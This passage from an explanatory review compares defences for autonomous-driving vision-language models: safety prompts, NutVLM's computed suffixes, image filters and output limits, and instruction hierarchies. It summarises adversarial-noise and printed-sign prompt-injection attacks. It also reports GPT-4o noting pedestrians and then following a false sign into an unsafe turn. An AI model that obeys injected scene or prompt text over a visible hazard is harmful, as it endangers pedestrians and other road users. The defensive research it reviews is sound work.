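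The reward for agreement corrected the mismatch and reduced path error, but it didn't reduce close encounters. Those fell substantially only when NVIDIA added a reward for safety, so a developer who wants fewer collisions has to train for that directly.

Even a score of 0.85 doesn't show that the reasoning controls the path, because a model can earn the reward by writing reasoning that suits the path it was already going to take. The edited-reasoning tests are better evidence. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded more to changed decisions than Alpamayo 1, which was not. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two models differ only in this later training. The training seems to have made the path more sensitive to the meaning of the text, but not the stated direction more reliable.

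Training has clear advantages over a prompt because it can penalise disagreement between the reasoning and the path over many examples, changing the weights that connect them. A prompt relies on the connection the model already has. Neither method adds information about the road, so a model that misreads a red light as green would still drive through it, even if its reasoning and path agreed perfectly.

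A prompt that makes the model write more also slows each decision. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model spent 70 of its 99 milliseconds per decision writing 40 tokens of reasoning. At that rate, another 100 tokens would take 175 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.4 metres.

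## Can a computed prompt do better than a plain sentence?

Computed prompts have done no better than plain sentences so far. The only one apparently tested on driving questions is part of NutVLM, Peng and colleagues' defence, which generates a new string of text for each frame it classifies as noisy. Its gain on attacked images was about as small as Text-Scene's on Dolphins, and its gain on clean images was larger, so the text may improve test performance in general but do little against the attack. Generating the text also takes extra time, and people can't understand it.

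### From camera frame to suffix

NutVLM begins with a detector that sorts frames into clean, patched and noisy. The detector reconstructs the frame block by block and measures the error in each block, since altered areas are harder to reconstruct than ordinary road. Noise spreads the error over the whole frame, while a patch concentrates it in one place. The detector therefore calculates a concentration score:

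C = (share of the error in the largest cluster of blocks) × (1 − evenness of the error)^0.8

A frame counts as attacked if its overall error exceeds 0.2 or C exceeds 0.03. An attacked frame counts as patched if C exceeds 0.02 and as noisy otherwise. On the driving dataset, the detector classified 71.89 per cent of frames correctly, compared with 48.37 per cent for the detector it was based on. Peng and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the weakest noise, which is hard to tell from no noise.

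If the frame is patched, NutVLM covers the suspicious area with grey and leaves the prompt alone. If the frame is noisy, it leaves the pixels alone and considers changing the prompt. A separate CLIP model first measures how well the frame and the prompt match:

match = cos( E_img(frame), E_txt(prompt) )

E_img and E_txt turn the frame and the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that CLIP can compare, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the match is 0.2 or more, the prompt stays as it is. Below 0.2, NutVLM takes the prompt's embedding, e₀, and adjusts a copy of it, e, over three steps to reduce this loss:

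L = average of [1 − cos( E_img(view), e )] + 0.1 × ‖e − e₀‖²

The loss has two terms. The consistency term is an average over randomly altered views of the frame, and it falls as the text embedding matches the picture more closely. The drift term grows as the embedding moves away from the original instruction.

Finally, a linear layer maps e into the driving model's embedding space, and NutVLM appends the vocabulary tokens closest to the result as a suffix. The published example is "pleasedel, remncar, thisvideo, del, !, !, !". Peng and colleagues label its parts "semantic negation", "context anchor" and "attention gain", but they give no measurements of the model's attention to support the labels. The suffix doesn't state a safety rule or anything else a person could follow.

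### Fitting text to an altered image

NutVLM fits its text to the attacked frame because it has no clean one. Peng and colleagues write that the consistency term captures the true visual context, but their CLIP model receives the same altered pixels as the driving model. Wang and colleagues also computed their noise mainly on CLIP. If the noise makes a red light look green to CLIP, text that matches the frame better will lean towards green. The drift term can't correct this, because it only ties the text to the original question, which contains nothing about the colour of the light. The best argument for the method is that the random views may weaken the noise a little.

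The optimisation may barely change the text embedding. For an embedding of length 1, the gradient of the consistency term has length at most 1, and the learning rate is 0.005. Three steps therefore move the embedding by at most 0.015, which turns it by less than one degree. A prompt with a match of 0.19 would end at about 0.20. If the software follows the published update rule, the suffix depends almost entirely on the wording of the question and very little on the frame. The recognisable pieces of the example ("please", "car", "this video") would fit an ordinary question about a driving clip. A different update rule could take larger steps, and comparing the suffix with one computed in zero steps would show how much the steps change it.

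### Higher scores without an attack

Peng and colleagues also tested two alternatives to the computed prompt on noisy images. One applied the grey masking that NutVLM normally uses only for patches, and the other put a warning sign in the corner of the image. The table shows how many points each added to the undefended Dolphins score.

| Noise limit | Computed prompt | Grey masking | Warning sign |
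|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | +1.80 | +0.96 | +2.12 |
| 0.02 | +0.19 | +0.84 | +0.33 |
| 0.04 | +1.39 | +1.33 | +0.86 |
| 0.06 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.49 |
| 0.08 | +0.88 | +1.51 | +0.76 |

The gain without noise is odd, because NutVLM is supposed to leave clean frames alone. Either false alarms changed many of the clean prompts, or this test bypassed the detector. Perhaps almost any change to the input can shift this score by a point or two. That seems more likely than Peng and colleagues' suggestion that the computed prompt improves the model's general representation of the scene, because the warning sign raised the clean score even more, and a sign in the corner contains no information about the weather or the traffic.

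The comparison doesn't show that the prompt is the right choice for noisy frames either. At the strongest noise level, masking gained 1.51 points and the prompt gained 0.88. The prompt's reported average over all five levels is slightly higher than masking's (44.99 compared with 44.80), but it uses a score of 46.83 at the 0.02 limit, which is the same as the clean score. Elsewhere, the paper reports 45.71 at that limit, which agrees with the scores for the six kinds of question. With 45.71, the prompt's average falls to 44.77, just below masking's.

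The headline improvement of 4.89 per cent also needs careful reading, because it adds an average gain of 1.06 points on noisy images to one of 3.83 points on patched signs, and these are different tests with different scoring. Both averages include the gain measured without an attack.

NutVLM's gains were on questions that matter less for safety. At the strongest noise level, it raised the score for time of day by 4.81 points and for weather by 3.10. The score for traffic lights fell by 4.26 points, from 59.03 to 54.77, and for detailed descriptions by 7.48.

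### Does the suffix counter the attack?

For Dolphins and the three general models, the next table subtracts the gain without noise from the gain at the strongest noise level.

| Model | Gain without noise | Gain under noise | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | +1.80 | +0.88 | −0.92 |
| InstructBLIP | +1.11 | +1.95 | +0.84 |
| LLaVA | +0.42 | +2.14 | +1.72 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +1.97 | +0.14 | −1.83 |

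The four protection figures average almost exactly zero. LLaVA's is the best, but other results for LLaVA suggest that NutVLM wasn't undoing the damage from an attack. PGD noise lowered LLaVA's score only from 43.93 to 43.91, yet NutVLM raised it to 48.28, so the gain of more than four points can't be a recovery. A suffix that improves answers generally would produce this pattern if the detector left most clean frames alone, so that the suffix was added mainly to attacked ones.

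NutVLM's strongest result is against PGD noise on Dolphins. The noise lowered the score from 45.03 to 40.27, and NutVLM raised it by 5.63 points to 45.90. That is three times the gain without an attack, so part of it is probably protection against the noise. Under FGSM noise, however, NutVLM lowered the score from 44.43 to 43.16. These runs used the whole system, and the detector may have sent some frames to masking, so it is uncertain how much the prompt contributed to either result.

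The best evidence for the prompt alone comes from patched traffic signs, where the questions ask what the vehicle should do. The computed prompt raised the average Dolphins score over the four attack levels from 51.7 to 53.8, but lowered the score without a patch from 55.57 to 54.89, so it helped only under attack, as a defence should. However, the gain is equivalent to about three more correct answers out of 140. Masking raised the same average to 56.4, so NutVLM uses masking for patches.

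None of these tests included a plain safety sentence or a random suffix of the same length, so the gains could come from the extra text alone.

### Learned prompts before NutVLM

Learned prompts began as a defence for image recognition with CLIP. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvPT, which replaces a phrase such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors that match attacked images to their correct labels. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method, APT, and got a substantial gain in robustness from a single learned "word". *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the vectors separately for each test image. More recent methods, such as *TAME* (2026) and *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), still build on CLIP.

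AdvPT, APT and TAPT have two advantages that NutVLM lacks. The first is that they work on CLIP, which recognises an object by finding the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. If an attack shifts the embeddings of dog images in a consistent direction, learned vectors can shift the label "dog" the same way. In a driving model, the text goes into a language model instead, and there may be no such direct correction. The second advantage is that they have more information. AdvPT and APT learn from the correct answers for attacked images. TAPT doesn't have the correct answer for the image it is processing, but it starts from vectors trained with labels and compares the image with stored statistics for clean and attacked images. NutVLM has only the altered frame and the question.

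Turning vectors into words can also remove most of their benefit. On 11 image datasets, APT's vectors raised the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly from 32.1 to 49.0 per cent. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the training but replaced each vector with the nearest word in CLIP's vocabulary. CLIP then classified 33.2 per cent correctly, compared with 31.9 per cent for ordinary prompts. NutVLM ends with the same kind of replacement, so its suffix may keep little of any benefit from the three steps.

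Zhou and colleagues did better, reaching 38.0 per cent, by searching the vocabulary directly. They used gradients to choose candidate words for each position, then tested combinations on attacked images and kept the one that best balanced correct answers and agreement with the original prompt. NutVLM, by contrast, does not test its suffix on the driving model before using it.

In tests by Li and colleagues, putting the random string "nsek ljsd iofw enjk" before the name of the object lowered CLIP's accuracy on attacked images from 9.97 to 8.53 per cent, while the plain phrase "this is a photo of a" raised it to 10.55 per cent.

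### What a manufacturer would have to manage

A plain sentence is much easier to check and maintain than any of the computed prompts.

| | Plain sentence | NutVLM's suffix | Learned vectors (AdvPT, APT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes | Only in fragments | No |
| What can an auditor check in advance? | The exact text | The procedure, but not every suffix | The numbers, but hardly their meaning |
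| What access does it need? | The prompt | The model's vocabulary embeddings | The embedding layer, plus gradients for training |
| How does it move to a new model? | Copy it and test again | Fit a new linear layer and test again | Train again and test again |

The most serious difference is that a computed prompt is harder to audit. A safety engineer can approve a fixed sentence and test the car with that wording. NutVLM can produce a different suffix for each noisy frame, so the engineer has to approve the procedure without seeing every suffix it could produce. After a crash, investigators would need a log of the suffixes to know what prompt the model had received. The procedure also lets the camera image influence the prompt, which a fixed sentence doesn't.

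Computing a good prompt can also depend on access to the model's internals. NutVLM doesn't change the driving model's weights, but it needs the embedding table for the model's vocabulary, which a company that rents a model from a supplier may not have. Peng and colleagues think their gain on MiniGPT-4 may be small because they lacked direct access to its language encoder.

Computing the prompt also slowed the system from 0.46 to 0.44 frames a second, adding roughly a tenth of a second per frame. This is a small share of the total time only because the rest of the system is slow. The same delay would add more than half to the 160 to 190 milliseconds that Alpamayo 2 Edge needs to plan a path. A fixed sentence adds only the time needed to process a few more tokens.

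A developer could combine the two approaches before the car is sold by writing a few hundred readable safety sentences, testing each on attacked and clean scenes, and installing the best one as fixed text. But that sentence might not work as well on other roads. When Zhou and colleagues chose words using one set of images, the words raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 percentage points on that set but by only 1.7 points on average across ten others.

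## Can a prompt stop the model from obeying words placed in the scene?

A prompt can stop some models from obeying words placed in the scene, but how well this works varies widely between models. In the most detailed test, an instruction to treat text in images as data worked well on two general vision-language models and poorly on a third. Such a simple instruction is wrong for a car, which must obey some of the words it sees, such as those on a road-works board. A car's prompt would have to separate genuine signs from false ones.

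A safety prompt is more likely to work against a scene-text attack than against image noise. The attack is readable text, so the prompt can warn about it specifically. The false sign also covers only part of the picture, so the visual tokens can still encode the pedestrian or the blocked road. The prompt then only has to make the model give that evidence more weight than the sign.

### Printed commands

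Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs that command drones and vehicles. Their attacker can display a printed sign but can't touch the vehicle or its software. A language model proposes short phrases and uses the failed ones to improve later proposals. The attack then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works best across many images of a scene, because the attacker doesn't know which frame the camera will capture.

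Burbano and colleagues report a success rate of 81.8 per cent on DriveLM, but they put DriveLM's questions to GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, two general models with no special training for driving. Wang and colleagues attacked the DriveLM model itself. On images that the search had not used, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent without a sign. InternVL2.5 chose it 51.3 per cent of the time with a sign and 33.1 per cent without one, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points.

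In one scene, GPT-4o braked for pedestrians crossing the road. When a false sign was added, it still noted the pedestrians but chose an unsafe left turn, explaining that the turn followed the traffic signal. In a test with a printed sign and a small robot vehicle whose path was blocked, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. It made this mistake in 88 to 93 per cent of the robot tests with printed signs, and in 4 per cent of those without. In another example, a false sign overrode a real stop sign.

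If these explanations are accurate, GPT-4o detected the hazard but gave the sign more weight, and an instruction might correct that kind of error. However, the tests with edited reasoning showed that a model's written reasons don't always determine its decision.

Burbano and colleagues tested no defences. They propose filtering the image or the model's output, training against false signs, and adapting methods that can guarantee protection against patches of limited size. They also explain why two simpler ideas fail on public roads. The first is to accept commands only from known people, as a smart speaker could with members of a household, but a car can't know in advance everyone who may direct it. The second is to prevent the model from reading text, but then it couldn't follow a road worker holding a sign.

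Models trained for driving may follow written commands less readily than GPT-4o does. Alpamayo 1.5 barely changes its path when a typed instruction changes, and it might respond just as weakly to a printed one. That would protect it from false signs but also make it bad at following real written ones.

### Treating image text as data

The most detailed results on prompt defences come from tests on office tasks. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models 100 questions about scanned documents and a software tool to use only if the user asked for it. The attacker added a line of text to each document to make the model call the tool. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with exactly the attacker's settings.

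The table shows how often the attack succeeded with each defence. In text extraction, a second model first copies out the words in the image, and the main model receives this copy together with the image.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat image text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
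| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging the image | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Text extraction, suspicious text left out | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full text extraction, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Chen and colleagues made the attack images without any of these defences in place, so the figures measure how well a defence stops attacks designed for an undefended model. An attacker who knew about the defence could probably do better.

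Much of the protection on Claude and Gemini came from the warning not to follow any instruction that appeared in the image but not in the cleaned text. Adding this warning to text extraction reduced the attack success rate by a further 16 percentage points on Claude and 30 on Gemini, but only 6 on GPT-5.5. The two plain instructions also did little for GPT-5.5.

Some of the reduction may come from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content. When Chen and colleagues moved successful attack text to a different document and question, with no defence, the success rate fell from 47 to 30 per cent on GPT-5.5 and from 85 to 56 per cent on Gemini, so the attacks evidently depend on details of the input. With the data instruction, GPT-5.5's rate fell by less, from 47 to 36 per cent, so a neutral sentence might have done as much. Gemini's fall to 14 per cent is much harder to explain this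 way.

Attacking a driving model could also be easier than attacking a model that calls tools. A tool call fails if one setting is wrong, whereas a driving decision may need only one word, such as "accelerate". An instruction that prevents an exact tool call might not prevent a wrong one-word answer.

A robot-arm experiment is closer to driving because the model plans physical actions. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) asked three general models to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets while a printed note lay in view. Over 5,670 trials, 20 attack notes succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore written instructions in the scene substantially reduced the risk, as did checking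 the plan a second time and masking the text.

The models' explanations suggest that an attack succeeds only if the model pays attention to the note and then obeys it. Models rarely obeyed a note without mentioning it, but they often mentioned a note and didn't obey it. They differed in how often they paid attention to the text and in how often they then obeyed it. A prompt could help at either stage, but one that stopped a model from paying attention to text would also stop it from using genuine signs.

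The defences didn't reduce the robot's ability to sort, but the task never required it to read a label. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences may impair tasks that require reading. Driving requires reading road signs, so any such impairment would appear immediately.

### Signs that a car must obey

"Ignore text in images" is a poor rule for a car because some text in the scene should change its decision. A driving model might still recognise a stop sign from its shape and colour, but it has to read a lane-closure board or a police diversion sign. Obeying all text is also a poor rule because anyone can put up a sign.

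Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured how often a model obeyed misleading instructions and how often it ignored legitimate ones. In their main comparison, GPT-4o planned edits to pictures that contained either a misleading instruction or a legitimate notice, such as a copyright warning. Without a defence, it followed 7.8 per cent of the misleading instructions and 55.9 per cent of the legitimate notices. A filter that removed every instruction found in the image reduced both figures to zero, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only successful attacks.

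Their own defence uses three separate model calls. The first copies out any text or symbols in the image, and the second judges whether they are helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following the sign if it was judged helpful and the user if it was judged misleading. This reduced obedience to misleading instructions to 1.1 per cent and raised obedience to legitimate notices to 99.0 per cent.

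Having a model copy out the text without judging it could make it follow misleading instructions more often. When the prompt added only this first step, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 36.0 per cent of them, up from 5.5 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 29.1 per cent, up from 11.5 per cent. A safety prompt that only asks a driving model to read every sign carefully could have the same effect.

Chang and colleagues also tried the defence on edited street scenes. An unprotected model turned because of a direction on a billboard, and in another scene it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. The three-step system got both right, but these are only two examples. Three calls also take longer than one, and a mistake in the second step could be dangerous, because if the system classifies a sign as helpful, it drops the user's instruction and plans from the sign alone. A false sign that passes the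 check therefore has more influence than it would without the defence.

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective filter for smart glasses, which scores the text in view for suspicious content and hides only the high-risk parts. This would leave most ordinary signs readable. But a false diversion sign can carry the same words as a real one, so a filter can't always detect it from the words alone.

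A usable rule for a car would have to cover at least three questions: whether the sign comes from someone with authority over the road, whether it applies to this car and lane, and whether obeying it is safe given everything else in view. The last is the easiest to put into a prompt. For example, the prompt could let text make the car more cautious but never make it ignore a hazard that the cameras show. The table compares this rule with a rule to ignore all text, assuming the model follows each perfectly.

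| Text in view | Right response | Ignore all text | Text can only add caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine road-closed board | Stop or find another route | Drives on | Stops |
| A false sign to proceed towards pedestrians | Brake | Brakes | Brakes |
| A billboard with a direction on it | Keep to the route | Keeps to the route | Keeps to the route |
| A false stop sign on an open road | Drive on | Drives on | Stops needlessly |
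| A police sign directing traffic past a red light | Proceed carefully | Waits | Waits |

The cautious rule handles the pedestrian case but makes false stop signs more effective. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes this weakness for spoken warnings, in which an attacker halts a robot with short, ordinary safety alerts and the robot responds as its developers intended. Filtering out words such as "stop" would prevent the attack, but the robot would then miss real warnings too. In a car, a needless stop is less dangerous than driving into pedestrians, but it can still cause harm.

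The police sign shows that the rule also needs an exception. Someone with authority can suspend a traffic rule, such as waiting at a red light, but no sign can make it safe to drive into a person. A better prompt would therefore let genuine traffic officers override signals but never let text override a physical hazard. The model would still have to tell genuine officers and signs from fakes, and an attacker can copy a uniform or a road-works board. A map could confirm permanent signs but would be least useful for temporary ones, which often matter most.

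### Commands inside the prompt

When an attacker uses a false sign, the model receives the safety prompt as text and the attack as an image, so it has at least some basis for telling them apart. That difference disappears if the attacker can insert words into the prompt. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes these two routes and gives a compromised task queue as an example of the second.

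In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted several kinds of text into the prompts of driving models. Some were commands a driver might give, including dangerous ones such as running a red light. Others imitated conversation in the cabin, and one was a malicious instruction to abandon the task and give a meaningless reply. Each test covered 5,689 frames from 250 recorded scenes. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA in the table are versions that Liao and colleagues rebuilt on the same base model as their own system.

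| Model | Path error, normal | Path error, driver commands | Collision rate, normal | Collision rate, driver commands | No valid path, malicious text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.69 m | 0.29% | 0.35% | 12% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.08 m | 0.58% | 0.55% | 44% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 m | 0.43 m | 0.14% | 0.23% | 51% |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 m | 0.43 m | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.6% |

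Liao and colleagues conclude that most models remained robust to driver commands. Path error changed little, which supports this, but RoboDriveVLM's collision rate rose by more than half. The rate is so low that this rise means only about five more frames with a predicted collision, so it could be due to chance. The scores also mix harmless and dangerous commands. If a model correctly obeyed a harmless request to turn, it would leave the recorded path and the turn would be scored as an error.

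The malicious instruction had a much clearer effect, leaving RoboDriveVLM without a valid path in half of the frames. Software can detect a missing path and switch to a fallback. An instruction that produced a valid but dangerous path would be harder to catch, but this part of the test didn't include one.

The adapted version reduced these failures from 2,916 frames to 32, but it did so by changing the model's weights. Before each test, the method took 32 unlabelled examples with the same kind of inserted text. It compared the model's paths from the cameras alone, the LiDAR alone and all sensors together, then trained the model towards the output it was most confident in. Because the malicious instruction always had the same wording, the model may have learned to ignore that sentence rather than malicious instructions in general.

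None of these tests included a safety prompt. Cabin conversation left OpenEMMA without a valid path in 51 per cent of frames and RoboDriveVLM in none. Liao and colleagues attribute OpenEMMA's failures to its lack of explicit task instructions, which hints that clear instructions might help, but they didn't add such instructions to check. A safety prompt in the same block of text as a dangerous command would have no special status, and the attacker's command might be more specific.

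### Ranking the sources of instructions

Chatbot developers try to solve this problem by ranking the sources of instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a common order, with the developer's standing prompt first, then the user, the earlier conversation and the results returned by tools. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. In a car, the manufacturer's safety prompt would rank first, above a passenger's request.

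Writing the ranking into the prompt seems to do little. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an earlier test with four sources of instructions. Models did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking hardly helped. The paper also cites evidence that models respond more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking. This fits the robot-arm results, in which notes that claimed official authority were among the attacks that worked on all three models.

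Training is more promising because it can reward the model for choosing the right source of instructions to follow. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), one model rewrites half of the users' requests to conflict with the standing prompt. The model being trained earns a reward only if it works out how the two relate and responds correctly. When only part of a request conflicts, it should reject that part and still help with the rest. A driving model could learn the same way to accept a passenger's destination but refuse a request to ignore red lights.

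*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, with outside data and tool results at the bottom. The model has to learn the right order for all ten pairs of levels. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training data for teaching the most capable language models to follow such a ranking.

Road signs are hard to place in a ranking of instructions by source. Text in a camera image would normally rank at the bottom with other outside data, so a passenger who said "drive on" would outrank a stop sign. The manufacturer could correct this with a top-level rule that genuine traffic signs override passengers. But real and fake signs both arrive through the camera, so a ranking by source can't distinguish them.

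*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* argues that the same email can be information in one context and an instruction in another, so the model has to judge from the situation which it is. A developer could train a driving model to make the same judgement with pairs of scenes that show the same words, first on a genuine diversion board and then on an advertisement. The model would earn the reward only if it followed the diversion in the first scene and kept to its route in the second.

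## How does a safety prompt compare with image filters and output limits?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the best image filter protected two of the three driving models better than either safety prompt. A later re-test on one of those models found no benefit from that filter or any other, so the ranking is uncertain. An output limit differs more clearly from a safety prompt because it can guarantee that every command obeys a measurable rule, as long as the measurements behind it are right. Neither a prompt nor a filter can guarantee what the car will do.

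### How the alternatives work

The comparison included JPEG compression, which is commonly used for photographs, as a filter. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the fine ones most heavily, so weak fine patterns disappear. This can remove much of an attacker's noise, but it can also remove distant lane markings and the edges of small signs.

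Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. If nine neighbouring pixels have the values 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 180, the central pixel becomes 101 and the outlier has no effect. (The paper that Wang and colleagues cite for this method uses the term differently. It runs an object detector on many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the median of the outputs. Wang and colleagues list their version among image transformations, so it was presumably the pixel filter.)

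Total variation minimisation looks for a smoother image z that still resembles the camera image x:

minimise ‖z − x‖² + λ × (sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels in z)

A larger λ gives a smoother result. Broad areas such as road and sky remain, while texture and thin objects tend to disappear. As a defence, researchers usually use a version that also drops some pixels at random and fills them in.

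Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are 8 levels, about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. The noise in the main experiment could shift a value by 25, more than half that distance, so rounding would often give the wrong level. Wang and colleagues used the method to detect attacks. Such a detector runs the model on both the original image and the rounded one, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

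Neural representation purification (NRP) uses a network trained to remove adversarial changes from images. Its developers altered ordinary photographs so that a fixed network's internal representations of them moved far from those of the originals, then trained the purifier to undo the changes. NRP needs no access to the driving model. One part of the attack by Wang and colleagues alters images in much the same way, so NRP may be unusually well suited to countering it.

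The output rules act after the model has produced its output. For Dolphins and DriveLM, the software searched each answer for extreme driving behaviour and replaced it with a safe action, such as continuing smoothly. For LMDrive, it capped extreme control commands, such as large steering angles. A cap can stop a violent swerve, but it has no effect if the model fails to detect a pedestrian and drives on at a steady 30 km/h, because none of its commands are extreme.

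### Scores under the same attack

The table shows the scores under the main attack, with the change from the undefended score in brackets.

| Defence | Dolphins | DriveLM | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.67 | 46.32 | 39.99 |
| JPEG compression | 31.80 (−2.87) | 44.76 (−1.56) | 42.35 (+2.36) |
| Total variation minimisation | 26.05 (−8.62) | 44.24 (−2.08) | 43.33 (+3.34) |
| Median smoothing | 34.95 (+0.28) | 47.90 (+1.58) | 46.62 (+6.63) |
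| Bit-depth reduction | 35.17 (+0.50) | 47.92 (+1.60) | 45.28 (+5.29) |
| NRP | 39.61 (+4.94) | 46.74 (+0.42) | 47.47 (+7.48) |
| Output rules | 35.21 (+0.54) | 48.03 (+1.71) | 41.38 (+1.39) |

NRP recovered the largest share of the lost score on Dolphins (48 per cent) and LMDrive (80 per cent). Both safety prompts matched NRP on DriveLM, where all three gained about half a point, but were far behind it on Dolphins. Text-Scene came fourth of the eight defences on LMDrive.

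NRP's gain on Dolphins is about five times the usual variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over Text-Scene on LMDrive is less certain, because the 2.94-point gap would be only about twice the standard error if both scores varied by 1.7 points between runs.

All eight defences raised LMDrive's score, although they have little in common. One reason may be that the undefended runs went unusually badly, which would make every defence look better than it was. The ranking of the defences on LMDrive doesn't depend on the undefended score, so it is more informative than the size of the gains.

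The output rules raised the Dolphins score by 0.54 points, nearly as much as Text-Chain did, although they look for extreme driving behaviour, which the Dolphins questions don't ask about. This rise gives a rough idea of how much a score can move when a defence should have little effect. On DriveLM, the same rules had the highest score of all. Some of that gain may come from the grading, because a standard safe phrase is likely to resemble many of the reference answers.

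Wang and colleagues conclude that image transformations were the weakest group of defences and that some made the models worse. JPEG compression and total variation minimisation did make Dolphins and DriveLM worse, but median smoothing, which is also an image transformation, came second on LMDrive and within 0.13 points of the top score on DriveLM.

They attribute the losses to filters removing detail along with the noise. This fits the results for Dolphins, which had to identify objects and describe scenes. LMDrive may have needed less detail to stay on the road, and it also had its laser scanner.

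### The clean image that a car doesn't have

A car couldn't use the defence behind the bit-depth result. When the detector caught an altered image, Wang and colleagues replaced it with the clean original. They had the original because they had made the attack themselves, but a car has only what its cameras record.

The score is better read as a measure of how often the detector worked. If each replacement restored the image's full clean score, the detector would have caught about one altered image in 20 on Dolphins, where the recovery was 5 per cent, and about one in five on DriveLM, where it was 22 per cent.

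A real car would need some other response to an alarm. It could reuse the last image that passed the check, but at 50 km/h an image one second old shows an obstacle almost 14 metres further away than it is. In the LMDrive test, Wang and colleagues ran the attack once every 50 frames, so a recent clean image may often have been available. But a device fixed to the lens could alter every frame, and the car would have to rely on other sensors or stop.

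### The re-test on Dolphins

Peng and colleagues tested the same six alternatives on Dolphins with the public dataset of attacked images. The table shows how much each one changed the score compared with the undefended model at the same noise limit.

| Defence | No noise | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | −1.83 | −2.67 | −2.08 | −2.46 | −1.61 |
| Total variation minimisation | −6.88 | −7.92 | −7.13 | −7.76 | −6.66 |
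| Median smoothing | +0.22 | −0.97 | +0.17 | +0.14 | −0.81 |
| Bit-depth reduction | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.52 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| NRP | +0.52 | +0.16 | +1.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Output rules | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.87 | +0.39 | −0.41 |

At the strongest noise level, the model scored lower with each of the six defences than the 40.86 it scored with none. NRP came closest, at 40.75. Four of the six differences are smaller than one point and could easily be chance, so it is safest to assume that those four defences had no measurable effect.

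JPEG compression and total variation minimisation clearly did harm, about as much on clean images as on attacked ones. This supports the explanation that they remove detail the model needs. It also suggests that they repaired almost none of the attack's damage, since any repair would have made the harm smaller as the noise grew.

The two experiments largely agree. In both, total variation minimisation lowered Dolphins' score the most, and JPEG compression lowered it by a smaller amount, while median smoothing, bit-depth reduction and output rules changed it by less than a point. They differ mainly on NRP, which raised the score by 4.94 points in one experiment and lowered it by 0.11 in the other.

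Part of the reason may be that the attack was weaker in the re-test. It lowered the undefended score by 4.17 points, compared with 10.21 in the original comparison, so a defence had less to recover. But if NRP had again recovered 48 per cent of the lost points, it would still have gained 2 points.

Wang and colleagues also made the noise for the public dataset differently, combining five false GPT-4o accounts of each scene and using five pairs of safety descriptions, whereas the main attack used one of each. Noise made from more varied descriptions may look less like the noise that NRP was trained to remove.

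Another possibility is that something in the later test had already removed the part of the noise that NRP can remove. The two groups' undefended scores at the 0.08 limit differ by 5.29 points, which is close to NRP's original gain of 4.94. Resizing or re-encoding the videos could have removed that noise, although JPEG compression didn't help Dolphins in the original test. Running NRP on the noisy frames before they are saved or resized would show whether this explanation is right.

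The settings could also matter, because Peng and colleagues used the defaults from each method's original paper, and a purifier tuned for one type of image may do poorly on another. So far, only one experiment supports NRP's advantage on Dolphins, and a second contradicts it. No one has retested NRP's larger gain on LMDrive, the model that drove.

### Patches that survive filtering

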